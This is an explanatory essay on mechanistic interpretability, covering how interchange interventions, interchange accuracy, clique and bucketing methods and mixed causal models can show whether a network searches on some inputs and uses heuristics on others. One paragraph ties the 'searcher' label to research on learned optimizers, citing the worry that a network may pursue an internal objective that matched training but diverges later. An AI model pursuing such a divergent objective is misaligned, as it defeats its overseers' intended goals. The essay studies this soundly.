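# Networks that search on some inputs and use heuristics on others: how to describe them and when to call them searchers

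## Search, heuristics and the test of swapping internal states

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples, but it doesn't record what procedure the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure from the network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. In some networks, researchers have found what looks like a search algorithm on some inputs and learned shortcuts on the rest. They have not agreed on how to describe such networks or when to call them searchers.

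A search algorithm finds an answer by stepping through possible states or moves. A route planner, for example, extends paths junction by junction until one reaches the destination. A heuristic is a simple rule that gets an answer from surface features of the input without stepping through possibilities, such as always taking the widest road. A network may contain many narrow heuristics, usually called a bag of heuristics, whose outputs add up to its answer.

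*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives Monte Carlo tree search and A* as clear cases of search. Both are standard planning algorithms that generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow down what remains. A less clear case is a chess player who looks for threats, which the paper also counts as search, though over threats rather than moves. An investigator who looked inside a network only for a list of candidate moves could therefore miss the search.

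Architecture also makes it harder to separate search from heuristics. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before it produces an output. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that efficiently carries out depth-first search (follow one branch to its end, then back up and try the next). In this construction, each further layer doubles the distance the network can look ahead before a move. This result makes the conclusion of the essay *Searching for Searching for Search*, that a network can only approximate an open-ended search and has to use heuristics to do it, too strong for bounded problems. But how far a given network can look ahead is still fixed, and the 2026 paper remarks that large trained models appear to search only approximately, partly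 by using heuristics. A network of limited depth therefore has an obvious reason to combine exact search with heuristics.

### Two routes to the same answer

A small tree is enough to show the difference. Node 1 has two children, 2 and 3, and node 3 has two children, 4 and 5:

```
    1
   / \
  2   3
     / \
    4   5
```

Suppose a network is at node 1 of a tree and must name the next node on the path to node 5. A search algorithm can start at the goal and climb. The edge into 5 comes from 3, and the edge into 3 comes from 1, the current node, so the next step is 3. A heuristic is faster. Node 1's other child, node 2, has no children, so the rule "avoid the child that is a dead end" leaves 3. This rule doesn't use the goal. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a path-finding transformer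 that climbs from the goal on short paths and can fall back on a rule much like this heuristic.

With goal 4 the two procedures agree again. They differ only when the goal is 2, where the climb gives 2 and the dead-end rule still gives 3. Either procedure would get a perfect score on a test that always put the goal deep in the tree.

Testing answers can rule out shortcuts one at a time, provided the examiner thinks of them. One better question is enough to rule out this particular rule. But a network could answer correctly for all three goals, without climbing the tree, by using a slightly richer rule: if the goal is a child of the current node, go there, and otherwise avoid the dead end. A larger tree in which both children of the current node have children of their own would break the richer rule, though a further patch might cover some of those trees too. Wrong answers don't show that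 search is absent either, because a network may climb correctly but run out of layers before it reaches the current node.

This happens outside toy examples. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, where the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the outputs disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. More pictures of the original kind would not have helped, because they prove that no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations if it never includes the combinations of shape and hue on which they differ.

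An older paper, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), tested BERT, an early language model, on logic problems. BERT scored highly on problems drawn the same way as its training problems but failed to generalise to the whole range of problems. The paper explains that even simple statistics of a logic problem reveal a good deal about its answer, and BERT had learned to use them. Such statistical features can be countless and very complicated, so a designer cannot simply remove them from the training data.

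### The search as a causal model

To look past the answers, an investigator first has to say precisely what the search hypothesis claims about the inside of the network. The standard way to write an algorithm down for this purpose is a causal model: a set of variables with rules that say how each is computed from the others. For the tree, the inputs are the edges, the current node and the goal. Between them and the output sits one intermediate variable:

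- C = the child of the current node that lies above the goal
- output = C

The climb from the goal computes C. A goal that is a child of the current node counts as lying above itself, so C is 2 when the goal is 2. The dead-end rule has a different causal model, in which a variable D represents the child that has children of its own, and the output copies D. On the original input, C and D are both 3, so the answer does not distinguish them.

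They respond differently when someone changes an internal value. Setting C to 2 in the search model changes the output to 2, even though the goal in the input is still 5. Doing the same to a network requires two more ideas, because nobody knows in advance where C would be or which pattern of numbers would stand for "2".

The location comes from a variable alignment, which is the claim that a given part of the network's activity, L, carries a given variable of the causal model. A full alignment also includes a translation from the numbers at L into values of the variable, although *PLOT* (2026) points out that the experiment only requires specifying which part to modify and how. The pattern for "2" comes from the network itself. The investigator runs the network on a second input where C ought to be 2, records the activity at L, and puts that activity into the first run. This is an interchange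 intervention, in which the network runs on a base input while one internal part is set to the value it takes on a source input.

In the tree example, the base input has goal 5 and the source input is the same tree with goal 2. The search model, with C taken from the source, predicts the answer 2. A network that carries C at L will also answer 2, but one that follows the dead-end rule will still answer 3, because everything it uses to choose a child is the same in both inputs.

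*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides this procedure into three stages: stating a causal model, searching for an alignment between the model and the network, and verifying the alignment with interchange interventions. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers and one part of it carries the sum of the first two. Replacing that part's state in a run on 1, 2, 3 with its state from a run on 4, 5, 6 should then give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The paper also compared swaps with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activity. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers could use probes to read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tried. When they used swaps, they found only a few locations where that relation affected the answer. A probe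 could likewise read C from a network that computes C but never uses it.

A single swap can still mislead. In the swap above, only the goal differed between base and source, so the answer would also become 2 if L carried only the goal and the climb happened later in the network. To separate these cases, we can use a source in which nodes 4 and 5 hang under 2 instead of 3 and the goal is still 5. C is again 2 on this source. The table gives the network's answer on the original base input after each swap, depending on what L carries. The search model predicts 2 for both swaps.

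| What L carries | Source: same tree, goal 2 | Source: 4 and 5 moved under 2, goal 5 |
|---|---|---|
| C, the child above the goal | 2 | 2 |
| D, the child that is not a dead end | 3 | 2 |
| The goal itself | 2 | 3 |

Only a mix of sources distinguishes C from the other two. Even then the test is inconclusive, because C is also the correct answer in this small tree. A swap made just before the output would give 2 in any network that answers base and source correctly, including one that uses the patched rule. Deeper trees are more informative because the climb passes through nodes that are not the answer, such as the node one edge above the goal, and each can have its own variable and swap.

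### From single swaps to a score

If the match holds for every possible intervention, the causal model is an exact causal abstraction of the network. Write τ for the translation from the network's numbers to the causal model's values, N for the network, A for the causal model, x for an input and i for an intervention on the aligned parts. The condition is that, for every x and every i,

τ(N(x; i)) = A(τ(x); τ(i))

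In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe this relation as all-or-nothing, so one failed swap breaks it. But a failed swap counts against the causal model and the alignment together, so the causal model could still be right if the network carries C somewhere other than L.

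Trained networks rarely meet the exact condition, so researchers report a proportion. Interchange accuracy, or IIA (for interchange intervention accuracy), is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For one variable C aligned to one part L,

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[ N(b; L ← s) = A(b; C ← s) ]

Here D is a set of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s, |D| is the number of pairs, and the sum is over all of them. N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on b with L set to its value on s, and A(b; C ← s) is the causal model's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are the same input in every pair, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

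If the tree's edges and the current node are fixed and the goal can be 2, 4 or 5, there are nine pairs of base and source. A network that carries C at L scores nine out of nine. The dead-end network always answers 3, and the search model predicts 3 whenever the source goal is 4 or 5, so they agree on six pairs. The dead-end network therefore has an IIA of 0.67 for an algorithm that consists of climbing from the goal, even though it does not use the goal at all.

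Dropping the inputs that the network gets wrong, a common precaution that Geiger and colleagues took in their 2021 study, makes the problem worse here. It removes goal 2 and leaves four pairs. The search model predicts 3 for all of them, and the dead-end network scores 100%. This score is weak evidence of search because the model predicts that none of the four swaps will change the output. Geiger and colleagues call a pair impactful if the causal model predicts that the swap changes the output. They accepted a set of inputs as evidence for their causal model only if it contained at least one impactful pair.

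IIA is also a weaker test than the exact condition. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA is based only on the output that the causal model produces under an intervention, not on the model's other variables or its mechanisms. A score of 1 is stronger evidence when it holds for all the variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets that result as showing that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm, which assumes that the experiment covered all those interventions.

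### Finding the part to swap

So far, L has been a part of the network that somebody picked out. Early studies tried groups of neurons one after another, which can fail even when the variable is there. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that computes "p and q" without error, but in which each of the two hidden neurons holds a mixture of p and q, like the coordinates of a graph whose axes have been rotated by 20 degrees. Swapping one neuron gives the wrong result, but the swaps work perfectly once the axes are rotated back. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, learns the right rotation. The investigator chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k. The method rotates the layer's activity on the base and source inputs, replaces k of the rotated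 base coordinates with those from the source, rotates back, and lets the network finish its run. Over many pairs of inputs, it adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the causal model's prediction, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The k coordinates define a linear subspace, a set of directions in the layer's activity that may involve every neuron in the layer, and this subspace takes the place of L.

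The gain can be large. The same paper trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. For the causal model that first checks each pair and then compares the results, distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best group of neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60. These scores come from the pairs used to fit the rotation, so they show that a suitable subspace exists but not how well it carries over to new pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to a much larger network, the language model Llama, to study how it does arithmetic on cyclic concepts.

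A second experiment in the 2023 paper is relevant to the tree. BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, passed every swap for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The researchers then looked for smaller subspaces within this variable's subspace, and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. At that point, BERT had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. The corresponding split failed in the equality network, which suggests that the network had computed the relation. A subspace in a path-finding network could likewise pass both swaps in the table by holding the goal and the edges before the network has done the climb. Finding C by this method therefore doesn't show whether the search has already happened by that layer.

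The label "searcher" matters in AI safety because the field defines learned optimizers by internal search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They stress that this depends on the system's internal structure, so its behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether it is an optimizer. They worry that such a network might pursue an objective that matched the intended one during training but departs from it in new situations.

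That definition suggests a yes-or-no answer, but swap experiments often give results in between. An IIA of 0.7 for the climbing algorithm could come from a network in which every swap works on short paths and most fail on long ones, or from one in which about seven swaps in ten work on every kind of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that a single overall score does not show how the failures are spread over the inputs. The first network could be described as searching when the path is short, but the second is hard to describe at all. The question is what to call a network when the swaps succeed on some inputs and fail on others.

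## The view that the network searches on part of its inputs

One answer is to keep the search hypothesis but limit it to the inputs where it works. Suppose the swaps for the climb succeed whenever the path to the goal has at most three edges, and mostly fail on longer paths. An investigator can then say that the network searches on paths of up to three edges and make no claim about longer ones. Engineers describe springs similarly. A spring stretches in proportion to its load up to some limit, and engineers keep this rule for light loads even though it fails for heavy ones.

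The claim that a network searches on some of its inputs is a partial abstraction, a causal abstraction that holds only on some inputs or only for some of the algorithm's variables. When it holds only on some inputs, the investigator should describe those inputs and report the abstraction's coverage, the share of all inputs that fit the description. For the other inputs, the investigator in effect uses a trivial model, which leaves the intermediate steps unspecified and so fits any network with the right outputs.

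The main advantage of this view is that it doesn't require explaining the whole network at once. The shortcuts the network uses on long paths may be numerous and hard to describe, but a partial claim can be correct before anyone has worked them out. A partial claim can also be tested more strictly, because we can require nearly every swap to succeed on the inputs it covers, while a claim that the network searches on all inputs would have to allow many failed swaps.

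The theory of causal abstraction allows for such limits. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) define abstraction relative to a set of allowed interventions. In one of their examples, a detailed model describes a physical object and a simpler model describes its energy. The strongest form of abstraction fails for this pair, but a useful weaker form holds if they exclude interventions on the object's mass. With interchange interventions, limiting the inputs also limits the interventions, because every swapped value comes from a source input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formalizes this as interchange abstraction, which requires the usual match only on a restricted set of input states.

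### Part of the inputs or part of the algorithm

The two senses of "partial" are easy to confuse. In a deeper tree, let P1 be the node one edge above the goal and P2 the node two edges above it. If the swaps for P1 and P2 both succeed on paths of up to three edges and fail on longer ones, the network matches the whole climb, but only on some of its inputs. If the swap for P1 succeeds on paths of every length but nobody can find a part of the network that carries P2, the claim covers all the inputs but only one step of the climb.

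*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) formalizes leaving variables out by using partial graphs, in which some variables of the detailed model have no counterpart in the simplified one. But if an omitted variable influenced two variables that remain, the simplified graph needs an extra link to show that they share a cause. An investigator who leaves out part of an algorithm may therefore have to change the rest of the diagram too.

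The choice of inputs can also hide how little of the algorithm the network carries out. On a path of two edges, the right next step is P1 itself, so the climb never needs P2. A network that can only look up the node above the goal would pass every swap on paths of one or two edges, but saying that it searches on short paths would overstate what a single lookup does. To justify calling the network's behavior search, the region has to include inputs on which the algorithm takes several steps, and the swaps have to cover the variables for those steps.

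### What one global score hides

A little algebra makes the ambiguity of a single IIA exact. Let q be the share of inputs in the search region, and draw the base and the source independently. Both fall inside the region with probability q², both fall outside with probability (1−q)², and the remaining pairs cross the boundary. Write a(in), a(out) and a(cross) for the share of successful swaps in each group. Then

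IIA = q²·a(in) + 2q(1−q)·a(cross) + (1−q)²·a(out)

If a network matches the search algorithm perfectly on 80% of its inputs, and only one swap in five succeeds when either input lies outside that region, its IIA is 0.64 + 0.064 + 0.008 = 0.712. A network in which every swap has a 71.2% chance of success, whatever the inputs, gets the same score.

The two networks differ in which swaps succeed. In a sample of 100 inputs, the network with a search region has a set of about 80 among which every swap succeeds in both directions. If the other network's failures are independent, its largest such set will have about ten inputs.

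The score also falls faster than coverage, since a pair needs both of its inputs in the region. It depends on the mix of test inputs too. Suppose the 80% figure came from a test set in which four paths in five had at most three edges. If we spread the paths evenly over lengths from one to ten, the same network has a coverage of 30% and an IIA of about 0.27. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) therefore writes every score as an average over declared distributions of inputs and of interventions. Coverage also needs a declared distribution of inputs, because "the network searches on 80% of inputs" means little until we know how often long paths occur.

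We also can't infer the coverage from the score without knowing how often the other swaps succeed. If swaps inside the region always succeed and all others succeed 20% of the time, an IIA of 0.712 implies a coverage of 80%. If the others succeed half the time, as can easily happen when there are only two possible answers, it implies 65%.

High scores can be misleading too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce a network's behaviour when researchers disable everything else. On a faithfulness scale where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, the circuit they found for addition in a Llama model scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, the task of recalling which object is in which box. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own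 task and 0.12 on addition. The single circuit they found for an even mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it was largely two mechanisms joined together. An investigator who saw only its scores would have had no reason to suspect this. Faithfulness is a looser measure than IIA, though, because it doesn't require a claim about what the circuit computes.

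### The largest set of inputs on which every swap works

Researchers had a way to look for such regions by 2020. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The relation between the two words determines the answer, but negation reverses that relation. For example, having a pug entails having a dog, while having no dog entails having no pug. Their causal model therefore stores the relation in one variable and reverses it if the sentence contains a negation.

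They drew a graph with 2,678 examples as its nodes, and joined two examples if swapping between them gave the predicted output in both directions. A clique, which is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, is a set of inputs on which the network always matches the causal model. The graph would have no edges if no swaps worked, and would be a single clique if they all did, in which case the abstraction would hold on all the examples.

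A complete set of swaps at one location took about seven million runs, so the researchers sampled swaps at each of the 36 candidate locations and ran the full set only at the most promising one. That location was in the third layer, at the changed word of the second sentence. They found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each pair had an edge with probability one half, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth.

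That comparison rules out luck, but not a match made up of swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Even at a location with no effect on the output, all the examples with the same word relation would form one very large clique. To avoid such a vacuous match, Geiger, Richardson and Potts required the set to contain both word relations. Their search enforced this by keeping examples that took part in swaps that changed the output.

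The largest clique also had a recognisable subject matter, since its word pairs used only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset. But its 98 examples are under 4% of the total. All four cliques together cover about 9%, and they do not form one region, because swaps from one clique to another can fail. The title's "partially embed" is accurate, but few readers would guess a figure that low from it, which is a good reason to always state the coverage next to the claim.

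The abstraction holds for at least the inputs in the clique, and may hold for more. Finding the largest clique in a graph is computationally hard, so the researchers used a greedy method that may have missed larger ones. They also point out that BERT might store the variable in different places for different inputs, or in only some of the neurons at a location.

In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues applied the same test to sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". They used 1,000 examples, which gives a million ordered pairs of base and source, and a causal model with many variables arranged in a tree. An LSTM, an older and simpler design that reads text word by word, showed none of the causal model's structure. BERT matched the model partially in both senses, since only some of the variables passed and each passed on a subset of the examples.

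Requiring every swap to succeed is a strict standard for a noisy network, since one failed swap between two inputs keeps them out of the same clique even if each works with every other input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call the test too rigid for this reason. They set a minimum IIA and ask how many inputs a causal model can cover while meeting it. On a Boolean logic task with 64 possible inputs, the single causal models in the comparisons they describe covered at most about half of the inputs at an IIA of 1, but every model covered all of them at 0.8. They also combine several causal models, which belongs with the view that the network runs a mixture of algorithms.

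So a coverage figure needs to be reported with its IIA threshold. In the network that searches on 80% of inputs, a set that only has to reach an IIA of 0.9 can include about 86% of inputs, including some on which the network doesn't search. With a threshold of 0.98, the set can include only about 81%.

### Sorting inputs into regions

*Bucketing the Good Apples* turns the clique test into a general procedure with four steps:

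1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment for a variable of the causal model, for example by distributed alignment search. The interesting candidates have an IIA well above chance but well short of 1.
3. Swap between all pairs in a sample of inputs, build the graph, and look for a large quasi-clique, a set in which at least 98% of the possible edges are present. The search starts in turn from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the set densest, until any addition would take it below 98%. The largest set found becomes one region. The search can then run again on the remaining inputs, and whatever is left at the end forms a region of failures.
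4. Train a classifier to predict which region a new input belongs to.

The researchers first tried this on a small GPT-2 model they had trained on a logic puzzle about six symbols. The right answer is (X and Y) or Z, where X means "the third and fifth symbols differ", Y means "the first and sixth differ" and Z means "the second and fourth are the same". They deliberately started with a crude causal model whose only variable was the final answer. This causal model had an IIA of about 0.78 at a location in layer 7, well before the answer is complete.

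The graph split into two regions, with IIA high within each and low between them. In one region "X and Y" was false, so the answer was Z. In the other it was true, so the answer was true whatever Z was. The location carried Z, and swapping Z between two inputs from the same region has the same effect on the output as swapping the final answer.

The formula for global IIA fits this explanation well. X, Y and Z are each true half the time, so "X and Y" is false on 75% of inputs. Every swap within either region should succeed, while swaps across the boundary at a location that carries only Z should give the predicted answer half the time. For example, if the source has "X and Y" true and Z false, the crude model predicts "true", but the swap transfers only the false Z. The total is 0.5625 + 0.1875 + 0.0625 = 0.81, close to the reported 0.78. The match is nearly perfect within each region, and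 the swaps across the boundary lower the global score.

However, only one of the two regions provides evidence about what the location carries. Where "X and Y" is true, the final answer is always true, so no swap within that region should change it. A location with no effect on the output would also have passed there. The procedure lacks an equivalent of the 2020 rule that a set must contain both values of the variable, and adding one would improve it.

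The same problem arises when the researchers repeat the procedure with "X and Y" as the variable. They find a region in which X is always false, so "X and Y" is always false there too. Their better evidence for this variable is a nearly perfect alignment at another location in layer 7. They conclude that the network computes (X and Y) or Z rather than the logically equivalent (X or Z) and (Y or Z).

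The second experiment is closer to the case of a network that searches only sometimes. The language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The researchers hypothesized that the model first works out the position of the relevant statement in the list and then looks up the name there. They swapped the model's activity at layer 15, just before the answer, between pairs of prompts from a set of 512. Only 24% of the pairs had an edge.

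The hypothesis held mostly for questions about the first three statements and the last one, and failed mostly for questions about the six in between. If the prompts asked about all ten positions equally often, the region where it held would contain 40% of inputs but only 16% of pairs, so the graph would be sparse even if the hypothesis were a very good explanation within that region.

A simple rule based on position ("first three or last") picked out a region with an IIA of 90%, in which 81% of pairs had an edge. A second classifier used internal features of the model extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activity into many separate components. It picked out a region with an IIA of 98%, in which 97% of pairs had an edge. The internal features evidently contain information about the boundary that the position rule misses. But a reader can use the position rule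 to see which questions the explanation covers, whereas using the second classifier requires first inspecting the model's activity on each prompt. For a claim such as "this network searches on short paths", a rule about the inputs is preferable, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Rai and colleagues found a similar dependence on position using a different method and a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit they identified for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

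The third experiment shows that a region can score very well and still provide almost no evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that carries the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. The best subspace had an IIA of 14.3% on held-out pairs. The procedure nevertheless found one region of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. A classifier then predicted which region new cities belonged to with 90% accuracy.

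But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change the answer, so these scores would be just as high if the subspace had no effect. The researchers rightly read the result as a failure, because the subspace separates a few large language groups and does not carry language in general. Counting the English and Spanish cities towards the coverage of the original hypothesis would misrepresent that failure as a partial success.

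### Can a well-chosen region make any hypothesis look true?

All these methods raise a worry because the investigator chooses the region after seeing which swaps succeeded. In the random network above, more than a quarter of swaps fail, yet an investigator who looks through 100 inputs will still find around ten among which all 90 ordered swaps succeed, and could report only those ten and claim a perfect abstraction on "part of the inputs". Asiaee warns more generally that investigators who adjust the evaluation set as results come in can easily overstate how well an explanation fits.

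The natural reply is to require that the boundary predict membership for inputs that weren't used to choose it. The investigator writes down a membership rule, draws new inputs, applies the rule before running any swaps, and reports the IIA on the inputs that the rule admits. The ten inputs that succeeded by chance in the random network would fail this test, because they share no property that a rule could use. The position rule for Gemma passes a test of this sort. But the classifier for city languages also predicts membership well, so a predictable boundary is not enough, and the test must also use swaps that are supposed to change something.

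Such a test needs more data than the size of the graphs suggests. By one of Asiaee's bounds, about 4,600 independent swaps are enough to estimate an IIA to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, provided the investigator fixes that number in advance. Swapping between all pairs of 512 prompts produces over 260,000 results, but each prompt appears in about a thousand of them, so they are far from independent. Asiaee also shows how to concentrate tests where failures seem likely, such as near a suspected boundary, without distorting the estimate. The investigator keeps drawing some tests from the original distribution and weights each result to correct for the oversampling.

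New inputs of the same kind may still be too easy a test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes cases in which removing a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proves brittle when the inputs change. If the rule is "paths of up to three edges", it also covers short paths in trees of unfamiliar shapes, and the investigator should test it there.

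The small tree from the previous section shows what can go wrong without this. If nodes 4 and 5 hang under either node 2 or node 3, and the dead-end network gets only inputs whose goal is 4 or 5, then the child above the goal is always the child that is not a dead end. Swapping between trees of different shapes changes the output exactly as the search model predicts, so the network has an IIA of 1 for an algorithm that it doesn't run. The rule against vacuous sets does not help, because some of the swaps change the answer. The boundary, "the goal is at least two edges away", is short and predicts new trees of this size perfectly.

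Step 1 of the bucketing procedure would hide the restriction, because keeping only correct answers removes exactly the inputs outside the boundary and makes coverage look like 100%. Coverage should therefore be calculated over all inputs, including those the network gets wrong.

The LessWrong forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* makes the same point with an even simpler system. The system's output depends on one input, X1, and not on another, X2. If the two inputs are always equal, a causal model in which X2 produces the output counts as a valid abstraction. One commenter replied that explanations that hold only for narrow sets of inputs are still worth having if they state the condition, here "X1 = X2". The author accepted that the condition makes the causal model's predictions correct, but denied that it makes the model a good account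 of the mechanism.

The stated condition is enough to predict what a network will do on familiar inputs, but it isn't enough to call the network a searcher. Calling it a searcher is a claim about which procedure produces its answers, and the dead-end network uses the wrong procedure on every input in its supposed search region.

One remedy is to find the region without relying on the success of the swaps. Rai and colleagues group inputs by which of the network's connections contribute most to each answer, then look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right, since similar connections could still carry out different procedures. If short paths formed a separate group before anyone ran a swap for the climb, a high IIA on that group would be harder to attribute to selection. This wouldn't expose the dead-end network, though, because that network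 uses the same connections throughout.

An input inside the stated boundary exposes it if the rival explanations disagree on that input. One example is a larger tree in which neither child of the current node is a dead end. A network that climbs up the tree from the goal still picks the right child there and responds to the swap.

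## The view that the network runs a mixture of algorithms

A partial claim leaves the network's behaviour on the remaining inputs unexplained, even if it could be explained. For example, list position explained the language model Gemma's answers mostly near the two ends of a list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that, in the middle of lists of twenty, the position signal is blurred and the same model supplements it with two other ways of finding the answer. A description that includes all three mechanisms covers the whole list.

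Describing what the network does on these other inputs would also make the claim about search more secure. Failed swaps for the climb on long paths could just mean that the alignment is wrong there. If swaps for D, the child that is not a dead end, succeed on exactly those paths, a heuristic becomes a much more likely explanation. The description would help predict errors too. If we know that a network prefers children that are not dead ends whenever the goal is far away, we can predict which trees it will get wrong. However, a fuller description contains more claims that could be wrong and gives the investigator more freedom to fit noise.

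### Taking turns or adding up

A switched mixture runs one algorithm on some inputs and another on the rest. A blended mixture runs two or more algorithms on the same input and combines their outputs. For a network that has to choose a child c of the current node, one formula covers both:

score(c) = w(x)·S(c) + (1 − w(x))·H(c)

S(c) and H(c) are the scores that the search and the heuristic give to c, and w(x) is the weight of the search on input x. In a switched mixture, w is always 0 or 1, while in a blended mixture it lies strictly between 0 and 1 on at least some inputs.

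The two kinds of mixture can give the same answer on every ordinary input and still respond differently to a swap. For example, suppose the heuristic selects child A on a base input and the search selects child B on a source input. The investigator swaps the part of the network that carries the search result.

In a switched mixture, the outcome depends on whether the swapped part also carries the switch. If it does, the base run switches to search and answers B. Otherwise, the base run ignores the search result and its answer doesn't change. In a blended mixture, the search result always has some weight. Suppose that on the base input, after weighting, the heuristic adds 3 points to A and the search adds 2 more. The swap moves the search's 2 points to B, so A's lead falls from 5 to 1 and the answer stays A. If the heuristic had added only 1 point, the same swap would have changed the answer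 to B.

| Network | Lead of A before the swap | Lead of A after the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, with the switch outside the swapped part | 3 | 3 | A |
| Switched, with the switch inside the swapped part | 3 | −2 | B |
| Blended, strong heuristic | 5 | 1 | A |
| Blended, weak heuristic | 3 | −1 | B |

IIA measures only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a blended network with a strong heuristic from a switched network whose switch lies elsewhere. Telling them apart requires measuring the scores as well. The reverse swap, from a non-searching source into a searching base, is harder to interpret. In a switched mixture, the part that normally carries the search result holds nothing meaningful when the network isn't searching, so there is no clear prediction.

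### Combined causal models

Pîslar and colleagues turned the idea of a switched mixture into a formal causal model. They start with several causal models that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. They then partition the possible inputs into cells Δ1, …, Δk, one for each causal model. A variable V that belongs to model j follows a piecewise rule:

- V = its value under model j, if the input is in Δj
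- V = ∅ (inactive), otherwise

One of the models is the trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the finished answer. It takes the inputs that no other model can explain. The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs that go to the other models:

strength = 1 − |Δ(trivial)| / (number of possible inputs)

Strength thus extends coverage to several algorithms at once. It trades off against faithfulness, measured by IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Strength is full when one model with internal structure covers every input, but many swaps would then probably fail.

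To choose the cells, they learn an alignment for each causal model separately and run swaps between all pairs of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. As in the clique and bucketing methods, the assignment is greedy. For each causal model, the procedure ranks the unassigned inputs by how well they score with the others, then adds them in that order as long as the average score stays at or above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest resulting set to the corresponding causal model and repeats with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model.

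They first tried this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after fine-tuning it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They could find a subspace for each number up to layer 4, but only for the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no causal model except the trivial one passed all the swaps. The sum of the first two numbers did better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second. At layer 7, combinations of two models, such as "the third number" with "the sum of the second and third", covered more of the 1,000 inputs than either model alone when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1, but this advantage disappeared at 0.8.

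The second task was to evaluate logical expressions of the form op1(op2(X) B op3(Y)), where each op either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged, B is "and" or "or", and X and Y are true or false. A network could evaluate the expression from the inside out, or first move the outer negation inwards using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (X and Y)" into "(not X) or (not Y)". At layer 10, single models covered at most about 50% of the 64 inputs at an IIA of 1. Combining a model that stores X or op2 with one that stores op2(X) raised this to 75%. Combining the model that stores op2 with one that stores op1(op2(X)), an intermediate step in the De Morgan method, raised it to 88%.

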